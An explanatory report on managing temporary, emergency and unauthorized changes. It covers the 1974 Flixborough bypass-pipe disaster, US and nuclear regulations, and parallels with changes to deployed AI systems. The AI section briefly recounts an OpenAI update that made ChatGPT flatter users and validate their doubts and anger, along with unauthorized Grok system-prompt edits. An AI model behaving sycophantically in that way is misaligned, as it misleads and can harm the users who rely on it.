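# Emergency, Temporary and Unauthorized Changes to Hazardous Plants and Deployed AI Systems

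## What counts as a temporary, emergency or unauthorized change

People who run chemical plants, nuclear power stations and AI services often have to change them while they are in use. They replace valves, raise temperature limits, install new software and rewrite the instructions a chatbot follows. Any of these changes can defeat a safeguard designed for the old arrangement. Hazardous industries therefore expect staff to propose a change, examine its dangers and get permission before they carry it out. Engineers call this management of change, or MOC.

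A temporary change is one that its makers intend to remove or review again by a stated date. An emergency change goes ahead with shortened approval because the people in charge judge that waiting for a full review would be worse. An unauthorized change lacks the approval that the organization's rules require. The standard example of the danger of temporary changes is the temporary pipe at Flixborough, an English chemical works, which failed on 1 June 1974 and led to an explosion that killed 28 people. Companies that operate AI chatbots now also make all three kinds of change, and a few have gone wrong publicly.

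### The ordinary procedure

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines a change as "any change, permanent or temporary, which may have some influence on safety conditions". OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, advice from the US workplace safety regulator, includes new raw materials, revised computer programs and altered alarms. Operators do not need to go through management of change (MOC) to adjust temperatures and pressures within limits the plant has already set, or to make a "replacement in kind", a like-for-like swap.

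eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US government's online text of the rule for such plants, defines replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". If a pump fails and a fitter installs another of the same model, the engineers' original reasoning about the pump still holds, and a second review would add nothing. The part need not be identical. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a glossary in 2008 that Sandia's *Management of Change* (2011), a training course from a US national laboratory, reproduces. Under that glossary an alternative part qualifies if the specification provides for it and it does no harm to the function or safety of the item or its neighbours.

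People misjudge the exemption for replacements in kind. CCPS's *プロセス安全の基本原則* (2024), the Japanese edition of its key principles for MOC, gives the example of a globe valve that is the same size as the gate valve it replaces but does not qualify, because fluid flows through it differently. It also describes a much worse misjudgement at an ink factory, which started up a new dust-collection system in October 2012. Engineers and executives had treated the system as a replacement in kind for an old wet scrubber, so nobody had opened an MOC. But the new system worked on a different principle, and somebody had added a vacuum-cleaning function to the design before startup. That left too little airflow, and hazardous material settled in the ducts. Four days after startup, a flash fire burned seven workers. AIChE (2022) advises plants that they may need a specialist just to decide whether a replacement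 is in kind.

An operator who still wants the globe valve writes a proposal describing the change, the technical reason for it and any time limit. Somebody then decides how thorough the hazard review should be. A small, well-understood change may need only a checklist. A complicated one may need a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the drawings and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature strayed from the design. The reviewers may require extra precautions. Once the plant has addressed those, an authorized person approves or rejects the change.

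Fitters install the valve only after that. Before the plant restarts, a team checks that the fitters built what the reviewers examined, that written procedures are ready and that operators are trained. Staff also update drawings, operating instructions and maintenance schedules. Some of this paperwork can wait until after the restart, though OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, a checklist based on CCPS's work, recommends setting a maximum delay, such as 90 days. The last step is close-out, when the person responsible confirms that no tasks remain. Marsh's *Management of change*, a paper for the insurance broker's industrial clients, adds that closing out a temporary change includes returning the plant to its original design.

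Other guides divide the same sequence differently. AIGA's *Management of Change* (2019), written for industrial gas producers in Asia, has eight steps, with separate steps for training and documentation. It also requires the owner of a change to send it back for review and approval if the design changes during installation, because the earlier review covered a different design.

### Duration, timing and permission

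"Temporary" describes how long a change lasts, "emergency" whether full review comes before or after it, and "unauthorized" whether the person who made it had permission. Under the US rule, a plant must settle the length of a change and its authorization as separate matters, along with its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, and any new operating procedures.

CCPS's 2008 glossary defines a temporary change as one made "for a short, predetermined, finite period". A repair that people expect to replace some day does not qualify, because it has no set end date. Reviewers need that date because they judge the risk over the stated period. They may accept a clamp on a leaking pipe for two weeks but not for two years. If the clamp stays on longer than planned, CCPS points out, the assumptions behind the original risk assessment become meaningless. Sandia teaches that a temporary change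 needs the same documentation, review and authorization as a permanent one, plus a time limit.

The same glossary defines an emergency change as one that cannot wait for normal MOC because the delay might endanger people, harm the environment, compromise security or cause "an extreme economic loss". The guides agree on imminent danger but differ on economic loss. Mosaic's *EHSS-Management of Change Program* (2024), a fertilizer producer's internal rules, also allows for "severe economic impact", and AIGA accepts as grounds the risk of failing to supply customers after equipment breaks down. CCPS has since taken a narrower position, that plants should not use the emergency route for changes that maintain or increase capacity to meet production targets. This seems safer, because a stopped plant loses money every hour, and if lost output were enough to justify an emergency change, almost any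 repair could qualify.

"Unauthorized" is defined less often. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, warns against "unauthorised design or operational changes" and reserves temporary operating instructions to authorised staff, but uses the word in its everyday sense. In practice, whether a change is unauthorized depends on the organization's rules at the time. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt (the standing text instructions that a model receives with every conversation) of its chatbot Grok. A cofounder quoted in Fortune (2025) said the employee had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The edit was unauthorized only if xAI's rules then required confirmation, and if they did not, the fault lay in the rules.

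A change can fit more than one of these categories. CCPS describes a plant where an automatic drum-filling machine broke down on a Friday evening. The shift leader improvised a way to fill drums by hand, opening the valve with a wrench, until maintenance staff could repair the machine on Monday. The fix was urgent and temporary. It also bypassed MOC, so it was unauthorized if the plant's rules required an MOC. A week later the machine had not been repaired and workers were still filling drums by hand. One of them misplaced a drum, and liquid splashed into an operator's face.

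### Approval and review

Reviewing a change means looking for what could go wrong with it, while approving it means giving permission. In everyday speech, "signed off" can mean either, and some procedures also fail to distinguish them. CCPS separates them firmly. It says that the purpose of the safety review is not to approve the change, and that reviewers should stay neutral about it no matter who proposed it or why.

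In the usual process described in AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, one person proposes a change, qualified people who are normally independent of the proposer examine its hazards, and often another person, independent of the reviewers, gives final approval. Smaller sites do not always have enough people to separate these roles. OSHA notes that reviewers sometimes also approve the change, and AIGA lets one person hold several roles as long as at least two competent people take part.

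Approval without review is the more familiar failure. The executives at the ink factory accepted a dust collector that had never been through an MOC, and their approval could not ensure adequate airflow in the ducts. The opposite can happen when a team studies a modification thoroughly and finds it sound, but a contractor installs it before the responsible manager has agreed. Even if the design is good, the manager may know of other work under way on the same equipment, and if no approval is on file, the next shift may not know that anything has changed. CCPS names unauthorized changes and poorly examined ones separately, and warns that either can create unidentified hazards.

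Someone with the authority to approve a change may not be the right person to review it. AIChE describes a plant engineer who was leading a project and had authority to confirm that all the reviews were complete. The engineer was also a licensed mechanical engineer and could plausibly have judged the design alone, but company rules required the mechanical engineering group to review it. The specialists there knew the device better and made sure that its maximum time in service matched what the company had recently learned about it.

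### The parts of an AI system that people can change

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software around it. When someone sends a chatbot a question, routing software picks a server, the server combines the question with the system prompt, and the model produces an answer. Filters may block the question or the answer. If the operator has allowed it, the model can also use tools, such as web search or email. Staff can alter each of these parts while the service is running, though some changes take much longer than others.

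| Part | What it is | Time to change | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds | Weeks or longer to train and test; a day or two to release | About a day, if the old version is at hand |
| System prompt | The operator's standing text instructions | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |
| Safety filters | Separate software that screens questions and answers | Minutes to hours for a setting; days or weeks to retrain a filter | Minutes to hours |
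| Request routing | Software that sends each question to a particular model and server | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, once someone has found the fault |
| Serving code | Software that runs the model on its chips and assembles the answer | Hours to days | Hours to days, once someone has found the fault |
| Tool permissions | Settings that govern what the model may do outside the conversation | Minutes | Minutes, though actions already taken stand |

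These figures are rough. Those for weights and prompts draw on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. The rest are estimates based on the kind of work involved, and published timings are especially scarce for filters and tool permissions. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model, GPT-4o, in about a year, and each required new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It released the faulty update over Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Making new weights is therefore slow, but restoring old ones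 is fairly quick, and a prompt can be changed or restored quickly.

Changes to routing and serving code are harder to classify, because finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had three overlapping faults of this kind in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in its worst hour on 31 August. A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted some answers from two models between 25 and 28 August, and from a third model between 25 August and 2 September. The last fault, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, affected another model for almost two weeks. Symptoms varied by hardware type, so users' complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic announced mitigations for all the causes in a 12 September entry in its public incident log, *Model output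 quality* (2025).

The compiler fault has something in common with the ink factory's dust collector. Anthropic runs the same models on several makes of chip, and an engineer could easily regard a move from one to another as a replacement in kind, even though the same weights may give different answers on different chips.

An operator can withdraw a model's permission to use email in a moment, but cannot recall the messages it has already sent. To a lesser degree, reversing a change to any other part in the table also leaves its earlier effects in place. For example, restoring an old prompt does not retract the answers people received under the new one.

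### Three cases

The Flixborough pipe was a temporary change approved without proper review. Plant managers decided on it at a meeting the day after they found a cracked reactor, and it went through no formal design or testing process, according to Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt was unauthorized and that its code review for prompts had been "circumvented". OpenAI's prompt patch of April 2025 fits the definition of an emergency change, although the company did not use the term or say who approved the patch or what testing it had. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, called the patch a temporary fix to cover the time until the rollback was complete, and that label also fits.

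## The Flixborough inquiry and the temporary bypass pipe

The Flixborough works belonged to Nypro (UK), which Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board jointly owned. It made caprolactam, the raw material for a kind of nylon. In one step, it reacted cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, with air in a row of six steel reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid ran downhill from one to the next. The reactors operated at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C in the open, so much of any large leak would turn to vapour at once.

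The government appointed a Court of Inquiry within four weeks of the explosion. The court's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), remains the main evidence on what happened.

### From the crack to the explosion

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5 and shut the plant down. The next morning they found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a pipe, and run the plant on the remaining five reactors. Nypro's workers finished the pipe by the evening of 29 March. After they fitted it, a nitrogen test showed a leak, so they removed the pipe, rewelded it and put it back. The plant was running by 4 am on 1 April, less than five days after the leak appeared.

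The bypass gave no obvious trouble for two months. People often glanced at it, but nobody inspected it closely. One witness noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure. On 29 May staff found a leak elsewhere and shut the plant down again. The section was then cool and at low pressure for the first time since April. This would have been a good time to examine the bypass, but the Court does not mention anyone doing so.

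During the restart on Saturday 1 June, the pressure reached 8.5 kg/cm² at about 6 am while the hottest reactor was only at 110°C, probably because nitrogen was leaking into the system. Further heating would raise the pressure above the working level unless operators released some gas. But nitrogen was in short supply, with no delivery due until midnight, so they had a reason to release as little as possible. Around noon the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before a technician vented it.

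Nobody knows exactly what the afternoon shift did, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments and records there. The Court thought it likely that the pressure had again risen to about 9.2, with Reactors 4 and 6 hotter than they had been in the morning. It did not blame the operators, since the safety valves were set to open only at 11 and such a rise was no cause for alarm. The bypass broke, leaving two 28-inch openings, and the escaping vapour exploded at about 4.53 pm. Of the 28 people who died, 18 were in the control room. The explosion also damaged 1,821 houses, and the Court noted that the toll would have been much higher on an ordinary working day.

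### The forces on the pipe

Short 28-inch pipes had connected the reactors. Each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated metal sleeve that stretches and shortens as hot equipment expands. Nypro reused the two bellows on either side of the gap and bridged the space between them with 20-inch pipe, the largest suitable pipe on site. The inlet of Reactor 6 was about 14 inches lower than the outlet of Reactor 4, so the bridge needed a sloping middle piece, which gave it a dog-leg shape.

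Pressure inside a bellows pushes outward along the line of the pipe. A circle 28 inches (71 cm) across has an area of about 3,970 cm², so at 8.8 kg per square centimetre the thrust is about 35 tonnes. The Court's figure of 38 tonnes is higher because the pressure also acts on the folds of the bellows, which extend beyond the bore of the pipe. *Froude Modeling of the Flixborough "By-Pass" Pipe*, a later scale-model study by Teng-yang, Sollows and Venart, gives the bellows a mean diameter of 749 mm, which makes the effective area about 4,400 cm² and the thrust nearly 39 tonnes.

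In a straight pipe, the thrusts from the two ends would meet head-on and cancel out. At Flixborough they acted along parallel lines about 14 inches apart, so together they tried to rotate the pipe, much as two hands turn a steering wheel. If T is the thrust and h the difference in height, the turning moment is T × h, or roughly 38 tonnes × 0.356 m = 13.5 tonne-metres. With no proper anchors on the pipe, the bellows had to resist this by pushing sideways on its ends. The sideways force on each is

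F = T × h / D

where D is the distance between the centres of the two bellows. The Court put F at about 2.8 tonnes. That is small compared with the thrust, but bellows are meant to flex lengthwise and in normal service should carry no sideways force at all. With enough of it they "squirm": the folds bulge out to one side and never return to their original shape. The same forces also bend the pipe, most severely at the two angled joints, where it can fold up like a jack-knife.

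The bypass pipe's only supports were four scaffold poles underneath. Workers had put them there to carry the weight of the assembly while it was being bolted up, and the poles were probably adequate for that. Nothing held the pipe down or stopped it moving sideways. A. B. Blackman, the engineer for that part of the plant, had sketched proper supports, bolted to the pipe's flanges and fixed to the reactor base, but nobody fitted them and he did not insist on it.

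Engineers could have foreseen the failure with the science of 1974, although nobody then could have reliably calculated the pressure at which the bellows would give way. The British Standard for such pipework called for guides and anchors, and the bellows manufacturer's guide warned against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support. The Court thought that Nypro's engineers would have seen the danger if they had read the guide.

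### Why the assembly passed its test

After the disaster, government researchers built a full-size replica of the bypass at Flixborough and raised its pressure until it failed. Others tested single bellows at Nottingham. Their results show that Nypro's own test could have revealed little.

| Pressure (kg/cm²) | What it was |
|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure |
| 9.0 | Nypro's leak test, with cold nitrogen |
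| 9.1–9.2 | Highest pressure in the late morning of 1 June |
| 9.8 | Replica's bellows squirmed at 160°C |
| 11.0 | Safety valves set to open |
| 11.2–11.6 | Single bellows squirmed at room temperature |
| 11.4 | 1.3 times working pressure |
| 14.3 | 1.3 times the safety-valve setting |

Nypro tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm² and found none after the second welding. This showed that the joints were tight, but not that the assembly could survive 11 kg/cm², a pressure the plant could reach before any safety valve opened. Nypro also ran the test at room temperature, and the bellows were weaker when hot. Bellows that held comfortably in the test might have had very little margin at 155°C.

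The British Standard required a test at 1.3 times the design pressure, normally with water. Water hardly compresses, so a pipe that breaks during a water test releases far less energy than one filled with compressed gas. The Court pointed out that Nypro's nitrogen test could itself have killed someone. It concluded that a test to the standard would "almost certainly" have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster.

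How certain that is depends on what "design pressure" meant in the standard, which the Court admitted was ambiguous. If it meant the working pressure, the test would have been at 11.4, within the range in which the Nottingham bellows squirmed when cold, and a stiff pair of bellows might have passed. Turney (2024), in *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today*, a review written fifty years after the disaster by a retired process-safety specialist, takes it to mean the safety-valve setting, which gives a test pressure of 14.3. The bellows would hardly have survived that undamaged. On either reading the test would have gone above 11, and the Court asked for the standard to make this explicit.

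Some summaries don't distinguish between strength tests and leak tests. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* states that nobody pressure-tested the installed pipework. The pipework had been tested for leaks, though not for strength.

### How the company came to build it

Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in 1974, and the company had not yet replaced him. The services engineer, whose qualifications were mainly electrical, was coordinating the engineering department. The Court said that Nypro should not have asked him to do this, even briefly. Neither the managing director nor the general works manager under him could provide the missing mechanical expertise, since both had trained as chemical engineers. The company knew that it lacked a mechanical engineer and had told its staff that they could call on J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer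 at a Coal Board subsidiary, but nobody asked him about the bypass.

The people at the meeting on 28 March saw the connection as "a routine plumbing job". They did not discuss alternative designs or notice that the two ends would be at different heights. Staff later checked that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could hold the pressure, but they did no calculations for the bent pipe or the bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

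Blackman was the only person at the meeting who seriously worried about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other five reactors. He was also overworked, and the Court thought that this worry and the difficult job of removing Reactor 5 distracted him from the bypass.

The unexplained crack did not directly cause the disaster, but the Court believed that waiting for an explanation would have kept the plant shut for several days, so the bypass would not have been a "rush job". The Court thought the extra time would probably have let the engineers recognize at least some of the problems. The wait need not have been long, since metallurgists at Dutch State Mines supplied test results a few days after the restart.

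Waiting would have meant lost production for Nypro but no danger to anyone, because the plant was already shut down, cooled and depressurised when the managers met. CCPS's current view is that plants should not use the emergency route to meet production targets, so by that standard the bypass would not count as an emergency change.

The Court found no evidence that Nypro put production before safety, and it absolved everyone of knowingly taking a dangerous course. But it also had "no doubt" that the desire to restart led people to overlook the risks. These findings are compatible, because a manager who wants the plant running may sincerely believe that it is safe and therefore fail to ask the question that would delay the restart. The Court blamed many people at and below board level, but not the workers who made and fitted the pipe, since they had accurately done what others had asked of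 them.

### What the Court recommended

The Court's central recommendation was that companies should design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also wanted an officially recognized, competent person to inspect and test any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification and before it went back into use, and it wanted water testing to be compulsory. When an important post was vacant, the Court said, managers should take special care over decisions that its holder would normally make or advise on.

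Some of this filled a gap in the law. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, told Parliament he was astonished to learn that such pressurised processes were apparently under no regulations (Hansard, 1975). The safety authorities had already begun preparing regulations.

Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, argues that the Court's recommendations do not cover everything a company needs to consider when it changes a plant. A pipe can meet every standard for pipes and still upset the relief valves or alarms around it, so somebody must also look for effects elsewhere. Management of change systems do this, but according to CCPS's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), companies did not generally have them in 1974. Turney believes that such a system, together with the Court's measures, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. It might still have missed the loss of Nypro's works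 engineer, who had resigned, because a company that reviews only the changes it plans may not think to review a resignation.

The Court proposed no deadline for removing or re-examining temporary modifications, though its lessons range from pipework standards and nitrogen supplies to the siting of plants and the strength of control rooms. It also mentioned no date by which Nypro intended to replace Reactor 5. Plant rules written since then often require temporary changes to have an expiry date. Whether one would have made a difference at Flixborough depends partly on why the pipe broke after two months rather than on the first day.

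### The dispute over the cause

Everyone who gave evidence to the Court agreed that vapour from the ruptured bypass fuelled the main explosion, but they disagreed about why the bypass had ruptured.

The Court concluded that internal pressure had been enough to cause the failure, but none of the experiments reproduced that failure. In the full-scale test, both bellows squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm² without breaking, and one burst only when the researchers raised the pressure to 14.6 kg/cm². In a separate test, the cold pipe buckled at 18.5 kg/cm².

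David Newland, an engineering professor at Sheffield, suggested why the bellows in the replica survived. When a bellows squirms, its volume grows, and the gas does work on the pipe and sets it moving. Soft bellows squirm at a lower pressure, and the motion may then stop. Stiff bellows squirm only at a higher pressure, so the pipe swings hard enough to fold them and tear them off. The replica's bellows were softer than average, so their survival did not rule out this violent sequence at Flixborough.

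Newland's calculations gave an even chance of this sequence at about 9.7 to 9.9 kg/cm², depending on temperature. At 9.2 kg/cm², roughly the pressure the Court thought likely on the last afternoon, the chance was low. The Court acknowledged this and called its explanation a probability that "would readily be displaced" if someone found a better one. Its closing summary is more confident than the analysis supports, stating that the conditions on 1 June were sufficient to break the assembly and did break it.

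The main rival theory concerned an 8-inch pipe close behind the reactors, which had a 50-inch split in it after the disaster. John Cox, a consultant to Nypro, and Keith Gugan, whom its insurers had retained, argued that this pipe had failed first. They proposed that cyclohexane had leaked from a valve with two loose bolts and caught fire. In their account, the flame heated a nearby elbow until it burst, and a small explosion then knocked down the bypass.

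The theory supplied the trigger that the Court's own explanation lacked, and the Court accepted that the bolts had probably been loose before the disaster. But the rest of the sequence was hard to defend. The flame had to heat the elbow without setting off a nearby sprinkler sensor or melting the aluminium box that was supposed to direct it. The metal had to reach about 925°C to fail within 20 minutes, the longest that the Court thought such a fire could have gone unnoticed. Gugan did not think that the flame could heat it beyond 900°C, and at that temperature failure would take about 100 minutes. Under questioning, he also agreed that flames would have come out of every gap in the box and that the sensor would most likely have detected them. Two metallurgists advising Nypro thought the damage fitted a simpler account, in which the 8-inch pipe had split in the fires after the main explosion.

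The Court compared the 8-inch theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another, whereas its own theory required a single unlikely event. This is a good reason to prefer the Court's theory to the 8-inch theory, but a weaker reason to believe it, because the Court may not have heard every possible explanation, and engineers soon suggested others.

Later that year, King's *Mechanism for a Transient Pressure Increase* (1975) proposed that water had collected in the reactors and suddenly mixed with the hot cyclohexane. The two liquids barely dissolve in each other, so each gives off vapour almost as if the other were absent, and the total pressure is close to the sum of their separate vapour pressures. Tim Snee of the Health and Safety Laboratory tested this in *Interaction Between Water and Hot Cyclohexane in Closed Vessels* (2001). According to Turney, Snee's work confirmed a sudden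 rise of almost 4 bar, enough to exceed the safety-valve setting under conditions like those of the restart. This could explain why the bypass broke that afternoon after surviving for two months. Because the plant's records are gone, the experiments can show only that such a rise was possible.

Teng-yang and colleagues suggested that the bypass failed through metal fatigue. In their account, liquid rushing through the pipe shook it near its natural frequency until a crack opened in the bellows at Reactor 4. The bellows then failed, and the pipe folded at normal working pressure. They ran water through a one-sixth scale model and concluded that such shaking was possible, but their evidence is suggestive at best because the model's rubber cuffs did not reproduce the stiffness of the steel bellows. In the inquiry's own tests at Nottingham, researchers cracked a squirmed bellows and shook it,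 and the crack did not grow. This is evidence against fatigue, though the researchers could hardly have reproduced two months of service.

Cox and James Venart, one of the fatigue theory's proponents, debated their accounts at a conference in London 33 years after the disaster. Operations Engineer's *Flixborough revisited* reports that Cox still believed the 8-inch pipe had failed first. He cited a sooty fan rotor that had landed some 50 metres away, in a direction that did not fit the main blast. But both men agreed that the design of the bypass was the ultimate cause of the disaster. HSE's online summary still lists a fire on the 8-inch pipe as a possible cause of the rupture, though the Court firmly rejected that possibility. Turney doubts that anyone will now improve on the inquiry's conclusions.

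On every one of these accounts, the bypass was unfit for service from its first day and a competent review before startup could have found that out, so it matters little for the design and testing of changes which account is right. The value of an expiry date depends more on the cause. If fatigue broke the bellows, the danger grew with every week of service, and an early removal date would have dealt with it directly. If the cause was an unlucky combination of heat and pressure, the pipe was not wearing out, but each extra restart gave it another chance to fail. On either account, a one-month limit would have removed the bypass in time, while a three-month limit would have been too late, and any limit would have left an unsafe pipe in use until the date arrived.

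### What an inquiry can establish

The Court sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. It took control of the site, commissioned full-scale experiments and had experts from opposing sides agree on test programmes. It could also question those experts in public until a theory's weak points came out, as happened with Gugan's. Few company investigations have these powers or this much time, so the Court's findings about what Nypro did are strong. The findings on the missing calculations, the leak test, the vacant post and the unbuilt supports do not depend on any theory of the rupture, and Nypro admitted the bypass's shortcomings early on.

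Even so, the inquiry could not recover some ordinary facts. Nobody had drawn the scaffold, so the Court spent almost a week hearing scaffolders, fitters and laggers describe where the poles had stood. It settled on poles with 6 feet 6 inches between supports. The replica, built before that evidence was available, had used 43 inches, which made the assembly harder to distort. Eyewitnesses were unreliable about the order of events, and the Court criticized Cox for having some of them re-enact what they had seen before testifying, since this could overwrite their memories.

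The Court's claims about what would otherwise have happened are weaker still. Hughes testified that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors if anyone had asked him. He may well have been right, but he testified after 28 people had died, and nobody can test how he would have answered a hurried telephone call in March.

A single disaster also doesn't show how often temporary changes fail. Other plants may have run for years on hurried bypasses that held, and no court would have investigated them. The Court took no general evidence about practice at similar plants because doing so would have delayed its report by many months. It still wrote that such a combination of errors was "very unlikely ever to be repeated", although it had no count of temporary changes or their failures on which to base that prediction.

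## What plant rules require of temporary and emergency changes

The Flixborough inquiry said companies should build modifications to the same standard as the original plant, but it set no limit on how long a temporary modification could stay in place. Regulators have since addressed this omission with both binding rules and advice. They have also had to decide what a plant may do when there is no time for a full review.

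### The US chemical rule

The US process safety rule applies, with some exceptions, to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas. Its paragraph on management of change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), requires a company's procedures to address five matters "prior to any change": the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the "necessary time period" and the authorization required.

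The paragraph does not use the word "temporary". It requires a company to work out how long it will need a change, but does not specify what must happen when that time runs out. Short changes do not get easier treatment. Even a two-week change requires the usual training and, if it alters the plant's recorded safety information, the usual check before startup.

OSHA's guidance on deadlines is in Appendix C, which is not binding. OSHA warns there that temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years" and may become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises employers to look actively for temporary changes and to set and monitor time limits for them. When the time is up, employers should use the management of change procedure to make sure equipment and operating procedures return to their original condition.

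An inspector could therefore cite a company for never considering how long a change would last, but would have a weaker case if the company had set a date and missed it. But the rule also requires employers to "implement" their written procedures, so a company that adopts an expiry rule and then ignores it is probably in breach. Oddly, a company that never adopts an expiry rule is in a safer legal position than one that adopts it and ignores it.

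### How much of the rule came from Flixborough

OSHA explained its reasons for the rule in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that announced it. The agency named only one accident, Flixborough, when it explained the paragraph on management of change. It called managing change one of the most important parts of a safety programme because many of the incidents it had reviewed "resulted from some type of change to the process".

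But Flixborough had happened almost eighteen years earlier, and the pressure for an American rule came from later accidents. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people, OSHA investigated US companies that made or used the same chemical. It found that its standards mostly dealt with workers' routine exposure and did little to prevent large releases. A leak at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people the next year. Explosions and releases at other American plants followed, including one at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989 that killed 24 people and one at an Arco plant in July 1990 that killed 17. OSHA proposed its rule that July, and four months later Congress ordered it to issue one that included written procedures for managing change. Flixborough influenced Europe more directly, as one of the accidents that led to the Seveso Directive on major industrial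 hazards.

None of this explains why OSHA included the "necessary time period". The agency received more than 175 written comments and almost 4,000 pages of testimony, but nobody commented on the list of five matters. OSHA adopted the list almost unchanged, without explaining each item. Companies did influence the surrounding text. Exxon proposed the definition of "replacement in kind", and Air Products persuaded OSHA to say explicitly that the paragraph covers changes to procedures as well as equipment.

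British guidance is closer to the inquiry's recommendations. HSE wants companies to design, build, test and maintain modifications to at least the standard the process requires, which is nearly what the Court asked for. But it acknowledges that no official guidance deals specifically with plant modification and that most companies write their own procedures. HSE gives no time limit for temporary changes.

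### What the nuclear guide adds

The IAEA, the international agency that publishes safety standards for nuclear power, covers temporary changes much more fully in SSG-71, its guide to modifying nuclear plants. The guide's examples include bypass pipes, wires that bridge an electrical contact, altered trip settings and disabled interlocks. An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action, such as opening a valve while a vessel is under pressure.

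The guide quotes an IAEA requirement that temporary modifications "shall be limited in time and number". The chemical rule doesn't limit their number. The IAEA does so because the risks accumulate, and for the same reason it asks reviewers of any new change to consider the temporary ones already in place. This quickly becomes harder as changes build up, because five temporary changes form 10 pairs that could interact, while 20 form 190. Few of those pairs will matter, but reviewers have to identify the ones that do.

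The guide is strictest about operating limits, the bounds within which a plant has been shown to run safely. Engineers sometimes need to change these limits briefly, for instance to run physics tests on a new reactor core. The IAEA requires the same assessment and approval for a temporary change as for a permanent one, and it prefers a permanent solution where a reasonable one exists. Before anyone disables a safety interlock, the plant should fully assess the need and arrange to restore the interlock promptly.

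Reviewers may apply the same assessment to temporary and permanent changes and still accept for a few weeks something they would refuse permanently, such as disabling an alarm while an operator stands beside the gauge. The IAEA rules out calling a change temporary to get it approved faster or to avoid a full assessment.

Many of the other requirements are meant to make temporary changes visible. The plant should tag each change where it is installed and at the relevant controls, mark it on drawings, and brief the shift crews before it takes effect. Its procedure should name who may propose, approve, install and remove such changes. Staff should regularly check whether each change is still needed and report on all of them to the plant manager, typically once a month. These measures are needed because the people who installed a bypass may be off shift or working elsewhere when it starts to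 matter.

### Whether an emergency excuses a plant from prior review

The US chemical rule has no exception for emergencies. It exempts only replacements in kind, and a company must address the five matters before "any change". This can be quick, since a minor change may need only a checklist. A night crew with the right knowledge could perhaps settle all five matters in half an hour, but it could not lawfully make the change first and settle them later.

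Operators can still respond to emergencies, because the rule also requires plants to write procedures in advance for emergency shutdown and emergency operation. An operator who follows one of these procedures is using the plant as its designers intended and does not need a change approval. Where stopping the process makes it safe, the plant can stop first and then review the repair.

Shutting down a plant also has dangers. OSHA originally proposed that companies fix any equipment outside its acceptable limits before using it again. Chevron, Amoco and others objected that this would force them to shut down whole processes over faults that were not always dangerous. Amoco added that shutdowns and startups are themselves hazardous and wear out some components. OSHA agreed, and the final rule lets a plant keep running with a defective part if the company takes the necessary steps to operate safely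 and makes the repair "in a safe and timely manner". This gives the company more time for the repair but does not appear to excuse it from reviewing what it does in the meantime, so a clamp fitted over a leak is still a change.

A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe by shutting it down, because its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. Even so, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally allowed no departure from a plant's licence under any conditions. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to force water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant was licensed, and its technical specifications, the detailed operating rules attached to the licence, prohibited isolating the tanks. NRC (1982) proposed an exception, observing that companies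 were understandably reluctant to break their licences and that "absolute compliance" could interfere with protecting the public.

The emergency exception, adopted in 1983 and now 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A threat to production would not meet this test, and the NRC did not intend the exception for cases where there was time to amend the licence. Part 53, a newer set of US reactor regulations, contains the same test (eCFR).

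### The emergency route, step by step

Plant rules specify who may approve an emergency change. The IAEA guide allows the responsible manager to approve one verbally when people or important safety equipment need immediate protection. At an American reactor, a departure from the licence needs approval from at least a senior operator, who holds a higher licence than the staff at the controls. Commissioner Gilinsky argued for this requirement when the NRC was drafting the rule, saying that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications.

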